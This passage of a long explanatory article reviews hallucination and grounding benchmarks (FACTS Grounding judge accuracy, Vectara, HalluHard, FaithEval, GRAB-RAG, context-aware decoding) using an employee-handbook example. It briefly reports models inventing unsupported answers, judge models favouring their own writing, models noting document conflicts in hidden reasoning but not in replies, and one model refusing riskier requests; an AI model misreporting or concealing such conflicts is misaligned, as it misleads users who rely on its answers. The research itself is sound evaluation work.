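| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

The margins of error are 2 to 3 points, so the second, third and fourth rows are effectively tied. Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 almost 20 points below GPT-5.

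These models have all since been superseded. The live leaderboard is on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. According to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test in March 2026 with 76.17%. Another model may have been able to score higher at the time, because the list evidently left some models out. The newsletter also listed Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leader on the suite's closed-book test with 63%, although Cheng and colleagues had already reported 76% for Gemini 3 Pro.

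### How often the judges are wrong

A score of 70% means that 30% of the answers contained something unsupported, but only if the judges were right. Cheng and colleagues published enough to check the judges' accuracy.

They compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 answers. The precision and recall they report imply that the human raters considered 252 of these answers grounded and 68 ungrounded. The two judges they chose did as follows:

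| Judge | Grounded answers passed | Ungrounded answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 (83%) | 35 of 68 (51%) |
| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 (73%) | 22 of 68 (32%) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed half of the answers it should have failed. GPT-5 was stricter, but human raters considered 69 of the 115 answers it failed to be grounded. A program that passed everything would have agreed with the humans 79% of the time, compared with 76% and 72% for the two judges. Cheng and colleagues selected on macro-F1 rather than agreement, because a judge that passes everything is useless. Macro-F1 averages a judge's performance on grounded and ungrounded answers. Both judges scored about 65, while passing everything would score 44.

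If a judge passes a share *t* of the grounded answers and a share *f* of the ungrounded ones, and the true share of grounded answers is *p*, the observed pass rate *q* will be

$$q = t\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as judge, passes 700 of 1,000 answers. With *t* = 0.833 and *f* = 0.515, *p* is about 0.58, so about 582 answers were grounded and 418 were not. The judge passed about 485 of the grounded answers and 215 of the ungrounded ones. If GPT-5 were the judge and also passed 70%, the estimate would be that about 93% of the answers were grounded.

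So the same pass rate can correspond to 58% or 93%, depending on the judge. These figures are rough because *f* comes from only 68 answers. From sampling error alone, the true value of the 58% figure could be anywhere from about a third to 70%.

The published scores average the two judges, which on average pass 78% of grounded answers and 42% of ungrounded ones. If those rates held for every model, a model whose answers were all grounded would score only 78%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 74.2% would mean that about 90% of its answers were grounded. Much of the apparent room for improvement on the grounding test may therefore be judge error, although Cheng and colleagues see "considerable headroom" in their suite as a whole.

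However, the rates can't hold for every model. They imply that a model with no grounded answers would still score 42%, but o3 scored 36.2%. Disqualified answers may explain part of this, since they can only lower a score. Some models' mistakes may also be easier for the judges to detect. The correction is therefore better for showing how uncertain a score is than for replacing it.

Changing the judges can move scores more than changing the model. The first version of FACTS Grounding used the same prompts with three older judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a test on 320 answers, they passed 85%, 71% and 72% of the ungrounded ones, respectively. LLM Stats still lists scores from around that time, including 87.8% for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the newer judges these models scored 74.2% and 69.9%, so comparing an old score with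 a new one would wrongly suggest that the models had become much worse.

Models also tend to rate their own writing higher, which is why Cheng and colleagues use judges from two companies, Google and OpenAI. The four best models in December 2025 came from those same two companies, and Anthropic no longer had a model on the judging panel. This doesn't prove bias, since OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and o3 did badly. An easy test would be to add a judge from a third company and see whether the order changed.

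Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from summaries on which automatic detectors had disagreed. Besides labels for unwanted and benign additions, their annotators had a "questionable" label for passages that a reasonable reader could classify either way. The best detectors were right only about half the time, partly because the cases were chosen to be hard, so this result is weak evidence of their accuracy on ordinary text. It shows where detectors fail, and that people would also disagree about some of the "errors".

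Vectara's researchers responded to such problems with FaithJudge, which they describe in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. This judge is a language model whose prompt includes hallucinations that people have already marked. For the handbook, the prompt would include some earlier replies in which a person had flagged the sabbatical sentence. The researchers report that such examples substantially improve the judge. Because somebody has to annotate the examples, the approach works better for a fixed set of test documents than for a handbook that keeps changing.

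### Avoiding judges altogether

Another solution is to generate the documents from invented facts. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) does this with a method called RIKER. It starts with a database of facts, such as which landlord leases which property to whom and at what rent. A program then uses templates to turn these facts into leases with varied wording and section order. Because the database holds every fact, including which clauses each lease lacks, a program can also generate questions and mark the answers without a judge model or human annotator. If a model may have seen the test in training, anyone can generate a new one.

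Roig argues against judge models and cites a validation study in which RAGAS scores correlated only loosely with human ratings (0.55 on a combined measure, where 1 would be perfect). He also cites a catalog of 12 biases, such as favoring longer answers or those in a certain position.

Roig tested 33 models. The best answered over 80% of questions correctly when the documents filled 32,000 tokens, but accuracy dropped significantly with longer contexts. Questions that required combining facts from several documents, such as the total monthly rent on all of one landlord's leases, were much harder than questions about a single fact. In the worst cases, models invented answers to more than 70% of the questions about things that weren't in the documents.

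Some models that were very good at finding facts in the documents still invented facts that the documents did not contain. An employer who tests an assistant only on questions that the handbook answers could therefore choose a model that reports annual leave correctly but makes up a sabbatical policy.

Template documents are tidier than real ones, with no outdated paragraphs or conflicting versions of a rule from two departments. Roig therefore claims only that a system that fails on his documents will fail on real ones, not that a system that succeeds is safe to use. That seems right, and it makes the method most useful for ruling models out.

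### Summaries, and whether reasoning hurts

Vectara has run a public leaderboard of hallucination rates since 2023. Each model summarizes a set of articles, and HHEM scores each summary. By late 2025 the top models had similar scores, so Vectara replaced the 1,000 test articles with more than 7,700 longer and harder ones, including technical manuals, legal texts and financial reports of up to 32,000 tokens. Hallucination rates rose for nearly every model. The lowest rate Vectara reported when it launched the new version was 3.3% of summaries, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Rates were consistently higher for complex articles and tended to rise with length.

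Declining to summarize an article doesn't count against a model, so a model could look good by summarizing only the easy ones. Vectara therefore publishes an answer rate, and its chart of the best 25 models includes only those that summarized at least 95% of the articles.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, attracted attention for their poor results. Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each did so in more than 10%. Small, cheap models did better than some of the most capable ones.

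This doesn't establish that reasoning causes hallucination. Vectara compared different models, which differ in much more than whether they reason, rather than the same model with reasoning on and off. Its prompt may also contribute to the gap. The prompt includes the instruction: "Summarize using only the information in the given passage. Do not infer." A reasoning model that works out a correct total from figures in the article breaks that rule, even though the article supports the total under Rashkin and colleagues' test. If HHEM gives such sentences lower scores, part of the gap comes from different definitions of support.

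Other measures give a different order. Here are some of the rates in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025):

| Model | Hallucination rate (FaithJudge) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.7% |

The three models with the lowest rates can reason before answering. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, which don't, had the highest rates. Results on FACTS Grounding are mixed. The reasoning model o3 scored well below GPT-4.1, but GPT-5, also a reasoning model, scored far above both. On this evidence, whether a model reasons is a poor predictor of whether it will stay within a document. A controlled experiment would run one model over the same documents with and without reasoning, using a judge that accepts valid inferences.

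### When the model has to find its own sources

The tests so far give the model its documents. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is harder because it requires a model to answer questions about law, medicine, research papers and programming and cite a source for each factual claim. The benchmark has 950 opening questions. After each reply, another model plays the user and asks a natural follow-up question, so any early mistake stays in the context.

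For programming questions the judge looks for invented packages and functions in the reply as a whole. In the other three fields it extracts individual claims with their citations, searches the web for each source, and reads the full text where necessary, including PDFs. It then checks two things: whether the cited source exists (*reference grounding*) and whether the source supports the claim (*content grounding*). A claim that fails on either count is a hallucination, and the rate is

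$$H = \frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{claims extracted and verifiable}}$$

In one example, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires answers that do not change over time, but a reader who checked only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten replies, which took about ten hours. The students agreed with each other on content in 92.5% of cases. The judge agreed with their consensus in 87.9%, compared with 81.8% for an older method that relied on search-result snippets. Ten replies from one field are a small sample for validating a judge used across all fields.

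The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of its claims. Without search the rate was about 60%. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, a news report on the study, gives 38.2% with search and 53.8% without for GPT-5.2 Thinking. On the questions about research papers, search did much more to fix the references than the content:

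| Claude Opus 4.5, research questions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Cited source wrong or nonexistent | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Source does not support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search nearly eliminates the invented paper, but not the real paper that contains something else.

Fan and colleagues found that larger models hallucinated less, and that hallucination rates rose in later turns as models built on their own earlier errors. Reasoning generally reduced hallucination, contrary to the impression from Vectara's leaderboard, but more reasoning did not always reduce it further. The Decoder explains that models that reasoned longer wrote longer answers with more claims, so they had more chances to make errors.

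Fan and colleagues chose not to test models on supplied documents. They argue that such tests don't separate a tendency to hallucinate from the ability to follow instructions, because a model that ignores "use only this text" may add a true fact from memory. This objection is reasonable for research on hallucination in general, but it matters less to an employer, because an assistant that ignores the restriction is a problem whatever the cause.

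### Tests of products in use

Benchmarks use questions chosen by researchers and test models outside the products built around them. Two field studies looked at what customers get. Magesh and colleagues, whose legal questions Fan and colleagues reused, tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases before answering. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, although their makers had advertised them as avoiding hallucinations. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so these figures combine factual errors with unsupported claims.

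In a European Broadcasting Union and BBC study published in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%. The criteria also included whether an answer separated opinion from fact and gave enough context, so the 45% measures journalistic quality more than support, while the 31% is more relevant to unsupported content.

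Both studies tested products that have since changed. Unlike tests that supply the model with the right document, though, they include everything that can go wrong between the question and the answer, such as a search that returns the wrong case or an outdated article.

### Why one model gets such different figures

The same models appear in several of these tests, with very different results. In this table a higher figure is worse:

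| Model | Vectara: summaries with a hallucination | FaithJudge: answers with a hallucination | FACTS Grounding: answers failed | HalluHard: claims hallucinated, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | | 6.3% | 30.1% | |
| GPT-4.1 | | 11.9% | 54.4% | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | | 31.0% | |
| GPT-5 | above 10% | | 30.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | | | 37.9% | about 60% |

Length accounts for some of the difference. Suppose each claim in an answer has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others. A summary with five claims will be fully supported about 90% of the time, but a long answer with 20 claims only about 67% of the time. Vectara caps summaries at a fifth of the article's length, while FACTS Grounding asks for long answers, so the failure rate on FACTS Grounding should be higher even with a perfect judge.

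The unit of counting matters even more, because HalluHard's figures are shares of claims and the others are shares of whole texts. The replies that Fan and colleagues' students checked contained about 12 claims each. If 30% of those claims were hallucinated and the errors were spread evenly, only about 1 reply in 70 would have no hallucinated claims. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share of such replies is probably higher, but 30% on HalluHard is clearly a much worse result than 30% on FACTS Grounding.

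The tests also treat unhelpful answers differently. FACTS Grounding marks evasive answers as failures, Vectara excludes refusals from its calculation, and HalluHard counts only claims it can extract and verify. The tests also use different judges, whose errors can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models' scores.

The summary figures are the closest guide for an assistant that gets the right pages of a handbook and writes short replies. Going by those figures, between 3% and 20% of replies from 2025 models would contain something unsupported. An assistant that writes long reports from long documents would do worse, and one that has to find its own sources would do worse still. These tests can't replace one on the employer's own documents. The employer could run a few hundred real questions and have a person check a sample of the judge's verdicts, both "supported" and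 "unsupported", to estimate *t* and *f* and correct the result.

### Closed-book tests measure something else

Some widely quoted "hallucination rates" do not involve documents at all. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of a firm that tests models, lists one such test, AA-Omniscience, as part of the firm's overall index. It asks factual questions that a model must answer from parametric knowledge. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right:

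$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{declined}}$$

A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20 has a rate of 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly. Only 20% of its replies were false. In a December 2025 snapshot of the firm's data, reproduced by the data site Voronoi, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 26%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 48%. These figures don't mean that the models invent a quarter or a half of what they write.

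The formula above can favor a model that gets far fewer questions right, as the closed-book part of the FACTS suite shows. Cheng and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% of these questions right and declined 1.4%. Nearly all the rest were wrong, so its rate by the formula would be about 94%. GPT-5 mini got only 16.0% right but declined 67.6%, for a rate of about 20%. The lower rate makes GPT-5 mini look far more trustworthy, and in one sense it is, because it usually declined when it couldn't answer correctly.

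Models that answer closed-book questions well do not reliably ground their answers in documents. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the best grounding scores, 69.9%, but answered only 30.7% of the closed-book questions correctly. Grok 4 answered 58.6% correctly and scored 54.7% on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro's closed-book accuracy was 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its grounding score was 5 points lower.

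An employer choosing a model for the handbook can therefore mostly ignore its factual recall. Its tendency to guess when it lacks the answer may be more relevant, since a question about sabbaticals puts the assistant in a similar position. But AA-Omniscience gives the model only a question, without the distraction of pages about other kinds of leave.

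## What happens when a document is wrong or contradicts what the model learned?

Suppose the employer is in the European Union and its handbook says, "The law guarantees every employee 15 days of paid leave." EU law guarantees at least four weeks, which is 20 days for someone working five days a week. An employee asks, "What is the legal minimum for annual leave?" The four-week rule probably appeared many times in the model's training data, so its parametric knowledge contradicts the handbook in its context. Researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*. The reply "15 days" is grounded in the handbook but false. The correct reply, "20 days", counts as a hallucination because the handbook doesn't support it. The model could also give the handbook's figure and add that the law seems to require more.

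### From swapped names to convincing falsehoods

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such conflicts by replacing the answer in a passage with another name. "The United States declared war on Germany" became "declared war on Taiwan", and the question was whom the US fought in the First World War. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

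$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of replies that give the original answer (Germany) and *p*ₛ the share that give the substitute (Taiwan).

The main tests used T5, an older model further trained to answer questions from a passage. After training on Natural Questions, it kept the original answer up to 20% of the time. After training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, it did so up to 75% of the time. Larger versions kept the original answer more often. On questions like those in the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

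People often overstate this work as showing that models stick to their memory. The memorization ratio was only 1.5% when none of the correct answers had appeared in the Natural Questions training data. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) also found little memorization when a model received several retrieved passages, and traced what remained almost entirely to the question-answering training.

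Swapping a name also leaves clues behind. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, gave ChatGPT a sentence in which London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument. It still answered "Washington D.C." They therefore had ChatGPT write complete new passages for the false answers. One of these claims that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites an official government website. The table shows how often two models kept to their memory when choosing between the two answers:

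| Passages supplied | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two against the model's memory | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| One for, two against | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| One for, one against | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| Two for, two against | 63.3% | 75.4% |

GPT-4 nearly always changed its answer when every passage contradicted what it had learned in training. It kept its original answer half the time when one passage supported that answer and two contradicted it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The order of the passages also mattered. PaLM 2, a Google model, kept its original answer 39% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72% when it came second. If a pipeline retrieves both the old and new editions of a handbook, the answer may therefore depend on which comes first.

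Giving way to a contradicting passage wasn't always a mistake. When ChatGPT answered from memory, it got about as many of these questions wrong as right, and Xie and colleagues kept the wrong answers in the test. In one example, the answer from memory gave the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage that contradicted it was correct.

### False passages and newer models

FaithEval, a benchmark that Ming and colleagues released in 2024, made false passages a standard test. *HalluLens* (2025) describes its three parts: contexts that lack the answer, documents that disagree with each other, and *counterfactual* contexts that contradict common sense or world knowledge. The FaithEval paper's title gives a counterfactual example, a moon made of marshmallows. In the counterfactual part, the correct answer is the one the false passage supports. Models had particular trouble with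 this part and often answered from common sense instead.

Later users of FaithEval differ on whether to include its counterfactual part. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, includes all 4,992 questions and treats an answer that follows the false premise as the faithful one. *Thomson* (2026) uses only the other two parts, a total of 3,900 questions, because they resemble legal work, where case materials may be incomplete or contradictory. A lawyer needs to know when two documents contradict each other, but would not necessarily want a model that repeats a false one.

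The best evidence on newer models comes from *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), in which Luo, Rath and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on FaithEval, Xie and colleagues' conflicts, and a new set. For the new set, they took advanced multiple-choice questions on health, psychology and economics and kept 86 that every model could reliably answer without a document. A language model then wrote a document for each question, arguing for a plausible wrong option.

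The models therefore knew the right answers, but they chose the document's answer in most cases on every set except FaithEval, whose claims are the easiest to recognize as absurd. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 relied on their own knowledge most often. Only about a third of replies mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models (Qwen and DeepSeek) mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the reply, and many chat products hide the reasoning.

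Luo and colleagues also put the false documents into realistic requests, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to refuse the riskier requests, while GPT-5.4 more often did the task and corrected the error. Only these two models complied less often when the stakes were higher, and this made little difference to how often any model flagged the conflict.

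Plausibility mattered much more. Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The models rated plausibility themselves, so an expert might have ranked the claims differently. Still, models seem to warn mostly about errors that a reader would notice anyway. The handbook's "15 days" is believable, so a model might well fail to flag it.

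### Missing and misleading evidence in GRAB-RAG

An employer might hope that an assistant that declines when it lacks evidence would also decline when the evidence is bad. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this with a benchmark called GRAB-RAG. It has 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, where the answer usually requires combining two articles. Each question comes with five passages, in up to four versions:

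- supportive: all five contain evidence for the answer, with repeats where necessary
- degraded: three contain evidence, and two are on a similar topic but lack the answer
- missing: all five are on a similar topic but lack the answer
- misleading: one evidence passage has a false answer swapped in, and the other four lack the answer

One misleading version of a passage names Anne Archer as the singer of a song instead of Tami Lynn. A clean swap was possible for 532 questions. Setiawan checked 200 swaps by hand and judged 13% incoherent, but excluding those made the models look slightly worse.

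The models were Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each used five abstention policies:

- *Context only*: answer using only the passages.
- *Abstain*: the same, but abstain if the passages don't contain enough information.
- *Reason first*: think through whether the passages are sufficient, then decide.
- *Memory check*: answer once under the abstain policy and once with no passages. If the answer from memory is confident and differs, abstain.
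- *Contradiction check*: use a separate small model to compare each passage with a confident answer from memory, and abstain if any passage contradicts it.

These are the averages across models and question sets:

| Policy | Answered, missing evidence | Answered, misleading evidence | Answered, supportive evidence | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
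| Abstain | under 1% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| Reason first | under 1% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Memory check | under 1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Contradiction check | under 1% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column gives the share of questions that a model declined under each of the other policies, out of those it answered correctly from supportive passages under the abstain policy.

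Under the abstain policy, no model answered more than 3% of the questions with missing evidence on either question set, but overall the models answered 41.6% of those with misleading evidence. That share ranged from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name is easier to notice in HotpotQA because it breaks the link between two articles. Of the answers to questions with misleading evidence, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. Having the models reason before answering helped only slightly.

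The memory check reduced the rate to 13.3%, but it also discarded half of the correct answers, mainly because the models' memories were poor. Without passages, they answered only 12% of the swapped questions correctly, yet they reported an average confidence of 91 out of 100 when they did answer. In a test with Llama on Natural Questions, Setiawan replaced the remembered answer in the contradiction check with the true one. The share of correct answers lost fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the share of misleading questions answered barely changed (7.4% to 6.9%). The check works if it can compare the passages with a reliable answer, but an assistant in use doesn't have the true answer.

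A memory check would be a poor choice for most of the handbook, since a general model has never learned this employer's policies. The check has no effect if the model responds that it has no information about them, but if the model guesses a typical allowance of 28 days, the check suppresses the handbook's correct answer of 25.

Poor memory in the small models also limits what these results show about larger ones. In most cases the small models had no correct knowledge for the passage to contradict, so GRAB-RAG mainly shows that they trust a plausible document, not that they abandon what they know. A larger model would know more, so it should lose fewer correct answers to a memory check, and it would have more chances to notice an error. The 41.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of a frontier model's rate.

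However, the weakness in the instruction applies to models of any size. "Abstain if the passages don't contain enough information" makes abstention depend on whether the evidence is sufficient, and a false passage can be sufficient. More knowledge doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the much more capable models Luo and colleagues tested followed false documents on questions they could answer.

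### Is repeating a false document a failure?

All three prompt-only policies in GRAB-RAG included the instruction to answer "using ONLY the provided context", and a model that replied "Anne Archer" had followed it. A person with only the same five passages would probably have given the same answer. GRAB-RAG counts that answer as a failure, but the counterfactual part of FaithEval would count the same behavior as a success.

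Here is how three kinds of test would mark replies about the legal minimum, if the handbook's "15 days" were the planted error:

| Reply | Name-swap test | FaithEval, counterfactual part | GRAB-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| "15 days" | right | right | wrong |
| "20 days" | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Declines to answer | wrong | wrong | right |
| "The handbook says 15 days, but EU law requires at least 20." | wrong | right | wrong |

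The name-swap test requires an exact match, whereas FaithEval accepts any reply that contains the expected answer. GRAB-RAG counts every answer to a misleading question as a failure, even a correct one, because it tests whether the model detects unreliable context. The last reply would help the employee most, but only FaithEval accepts it, and only because it contains "15 days", since none of the three tests gives credit for the warning.

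So the same change in a model's behavior can count as improved faithfulness in one paper and greater gullibility in another. GRAB-RAG's scoring is reasonable for testing defenses against planted falsehoods, but it doesn't show that a model disobeyed its instructions. FaithEval's scoring doesn't measure whether obeying them was a good idea.

### When a model should defer to the document

How a model should treat a document depends largely on whether the document creates a fact or only reports it. An employer decides how much leave to offer above the legal minimum, so a handbook figure of 25 days is more or less definitive, whatever the model has learned about other companies. By contrast, a misplaced decimal point in a hospital's dosing sheet doesn't change the safe dose of the drug, and a model that repeats the error could help to poison a patient. The employer's handbook sets the leave allowance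 but only reports the legal minimum, so a single rule for the whole handbook won't work well.

The document may be right and the model out of date, even for facts that the document only reports. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which LLaMA, an early Meta model, was given a text saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, LLaMA answered "Two". A model would make the same mistake if the law on leave had changed last month and it "corrected" the handbook from memory.

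A model that flags the conflict doesn't have to decide which source is right. The employee learns that the sources disagree and can ask the personnel office. Luo and colleagues argue that a model should also make clear which claims come from the document and which from its own knowledge, so the reader can verify them. For the legal minimum, this takes one extra sentence. For a drug dose, a warning may not be enough, and it would be safer to withhold the number until a pharmacist has checked it.

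Luo and colleagues also found that models occasionally reported a conflict even when the document had been written to support the correct answer. Employees who see too many false warnings will start to ignore them. A strict instruction to use only the handbook also forbids these warnings, since they rely on outside knowledge, so the operator has to make an exception, such as "Answer from the handbook, but if a statement about the law or safety looks wrong, say so and refer the employee to the personnel office." This seems the best rule for a handbook assistant, but Luo and colleagues used no system prompt, so their results don't show how much it would help. Somebody still has to keep the handbook correct, because models miss most of the plausible errors.

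### Making a model follow its context more closely

Some methods push in the other direction and strengthen deference. In context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced, the model computes the probability of each possible next token twice, with and without the document, and favors tokens that the document made more likely:

$$\tilde{p}(y) \propto p(y \mid c, x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid c, x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

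Here *y* is the next token, *c* is the document, and *x* is the question with the answer so far. α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for knowledge conflicts.

Suppose that the model is about to state the legal minimum and that only two words are possible:

| Next word | Without the handbook | With the handbook | After adjustment (α = 1) |
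|---|---|---|---|
| "fifteen" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "twenty" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

For "fifteen" the formula gives 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.1) = 1.6, and for "twenty" it gives 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.9) = 0.4. Dividing each by their sum, 2.0, gives the last column. The handbook had raised the probability of "fifteen" but left "twenty" more likely, and the adjustment then made "fifteen" the more likely answer. The formula doesn't account for whether the document is true. If the handbook were right, this change would be an improvement, but since it is wrong, the method has turned a probably correct answer into a probably incorrect one.

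The published results have the same ambiguity. On NQ-Swap, a set of questions with swapped names in the passages, the method raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%, but the false name counts as the correct answer there. More reassuringly, the model's score on the unaltered passages also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%. Two versions of FLAN-T5, a model already trained on those questions, lost 1.5 and 3 points on the unaltered passages. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), a later paper, aims to prevent this kind of method from making answers worse. The original method also roughly doubles the computation per token and needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't fully provide.

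Training can have a similar effect. Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the training data, which reduced the memorization ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered questions from outside the training data rose by 4 to 7 points. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) train a model using rewards based on a second model's answers to general questions about the first model's output, such as whether it is correct. They report that this also makes the trained model more faithful to its context. However, a model trained to rely on every passage will also rely on passages that are false.

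### What a document changes inside the model

Each layer of a model turns the context into *hidden states*, long lists of numbers that the next layer uses. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) examines the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. The study covered three models, including Gemma3-27B, and compared prompts with no passage to prompts with relevant, distracting (on topic but unhelpful) or random passages.

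Compared with giving the model no passage, random passages changed its internal state the most, and the model abstained more often when the change was large. Relevant passages changed the state surprisingly little. Random passages were already distinct from the others in the middle layers, but relevant and distracting passages overlapped until much later layers and never separated completely. Yeh and Li did not test false passages. But a false sentence about the legal minimum is on topic, so whatever lets a model recognize random text probably wouldn't help it recognize that sentence as false.

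In the later layers, the state with a relevant passage moved back towards the state without one. Yeh and Li conclude that these layers rely increasingly on parametric knowledge, which would help to explain why LLaMA kept answering "Two". The distance between states is an imperfect measure of a passage's influence, though. On trivia questions that Gemma could not answer alone, a relevant passage moved the state little but led to correct answers 65% of the time and wrong answers 28% of the time.

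A model's internal activations may also show which source it is using. *MemoReason* (2026) cites work by Tighidet and colleagues that used activations to predict whether a model would follow its context or its memory in controlled conflicts between the two. An operator with access to those activations could use such a predictor to label an answer "from memory" or "from the handbook". The label would be useful to an employee asking about the legal minimum, but it wouldn't show which source was right.

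## Does a model decline when the documents do not hold the answer?

Even a correct, up-to-date handbook leaves things out. If an employee asks about something the handbook doesn't cover, an assistant restricted to it should say so. To measure how often models do this, researchers first need a way to decide whether a set of documents holds the answer to a question.

### Sufficient context

Joren and colleagues define this in terms of a question *Q* and a context *C*:

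$$\text{sufficient}(Q, C) \iff \text{some } A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given } C$$

A "plausible" answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. Rashkin and colleagues' test of support checks a given answer against the source, whereas the test for sufficient context doesn't need an answer, so a system can apply it before the model replies.

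A reader may combine facts from the context but may not guess. A context that says only "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient to say where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

Joren and colleagues count a context as sufficient for an ambiguous question only if it both settles what the question means and answers it. Their example is "What sport does Mia play?" with a context that mentions two people called Mia, one from New York who plays basketball and one from California who plays volleyball. They count this context as sufficient because it has an answer for either Mia. This seems to conflict with the first half of their rule, since nothing in the context shows which Mia the user meant. For another question, about the spouse of "a cast member" of a film, they class the context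 as insufficient because it names many cast members.

The handbook has sufficient context for "How much leave do I get?" if we follow the Mia example, but not if we follow the cast example. Neither label determines the right response, since the assistant should neither decline nor simply say "25 days".

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, to label questions in bulk. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, but with so few cases, its true accuracy could be from about 87% to 96%. They then sorted three sets of questions. In one, Musique, where each answer requires combining two to four facts, the context was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

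When the context was insufficient, the 2024 models tested often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. But they gave a correct answer in 35% to 62% of cases, mostly because they had learned it in training. Other correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, or combined partial information from the context with what the model had already learned. For example, the context might list the actresses in a film, and the model might have learned which role one of them played on television.

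These correct answers are useful in a general search tool, which would lose them if it declined whenever the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues therefore used a simple statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the language model's own estimate of its chance of being right. The system abstained when the predicted risk was too high. Among the questions it answered, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 2–10% compared with using the language model's confidence alone, depending on the model and the questions. For a handbook assistant, a correct answer from memory is still a hallucination in the sense used here, so a reliable "insufficient" label would be reason enough to decline.

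### When an answer is worth the risk

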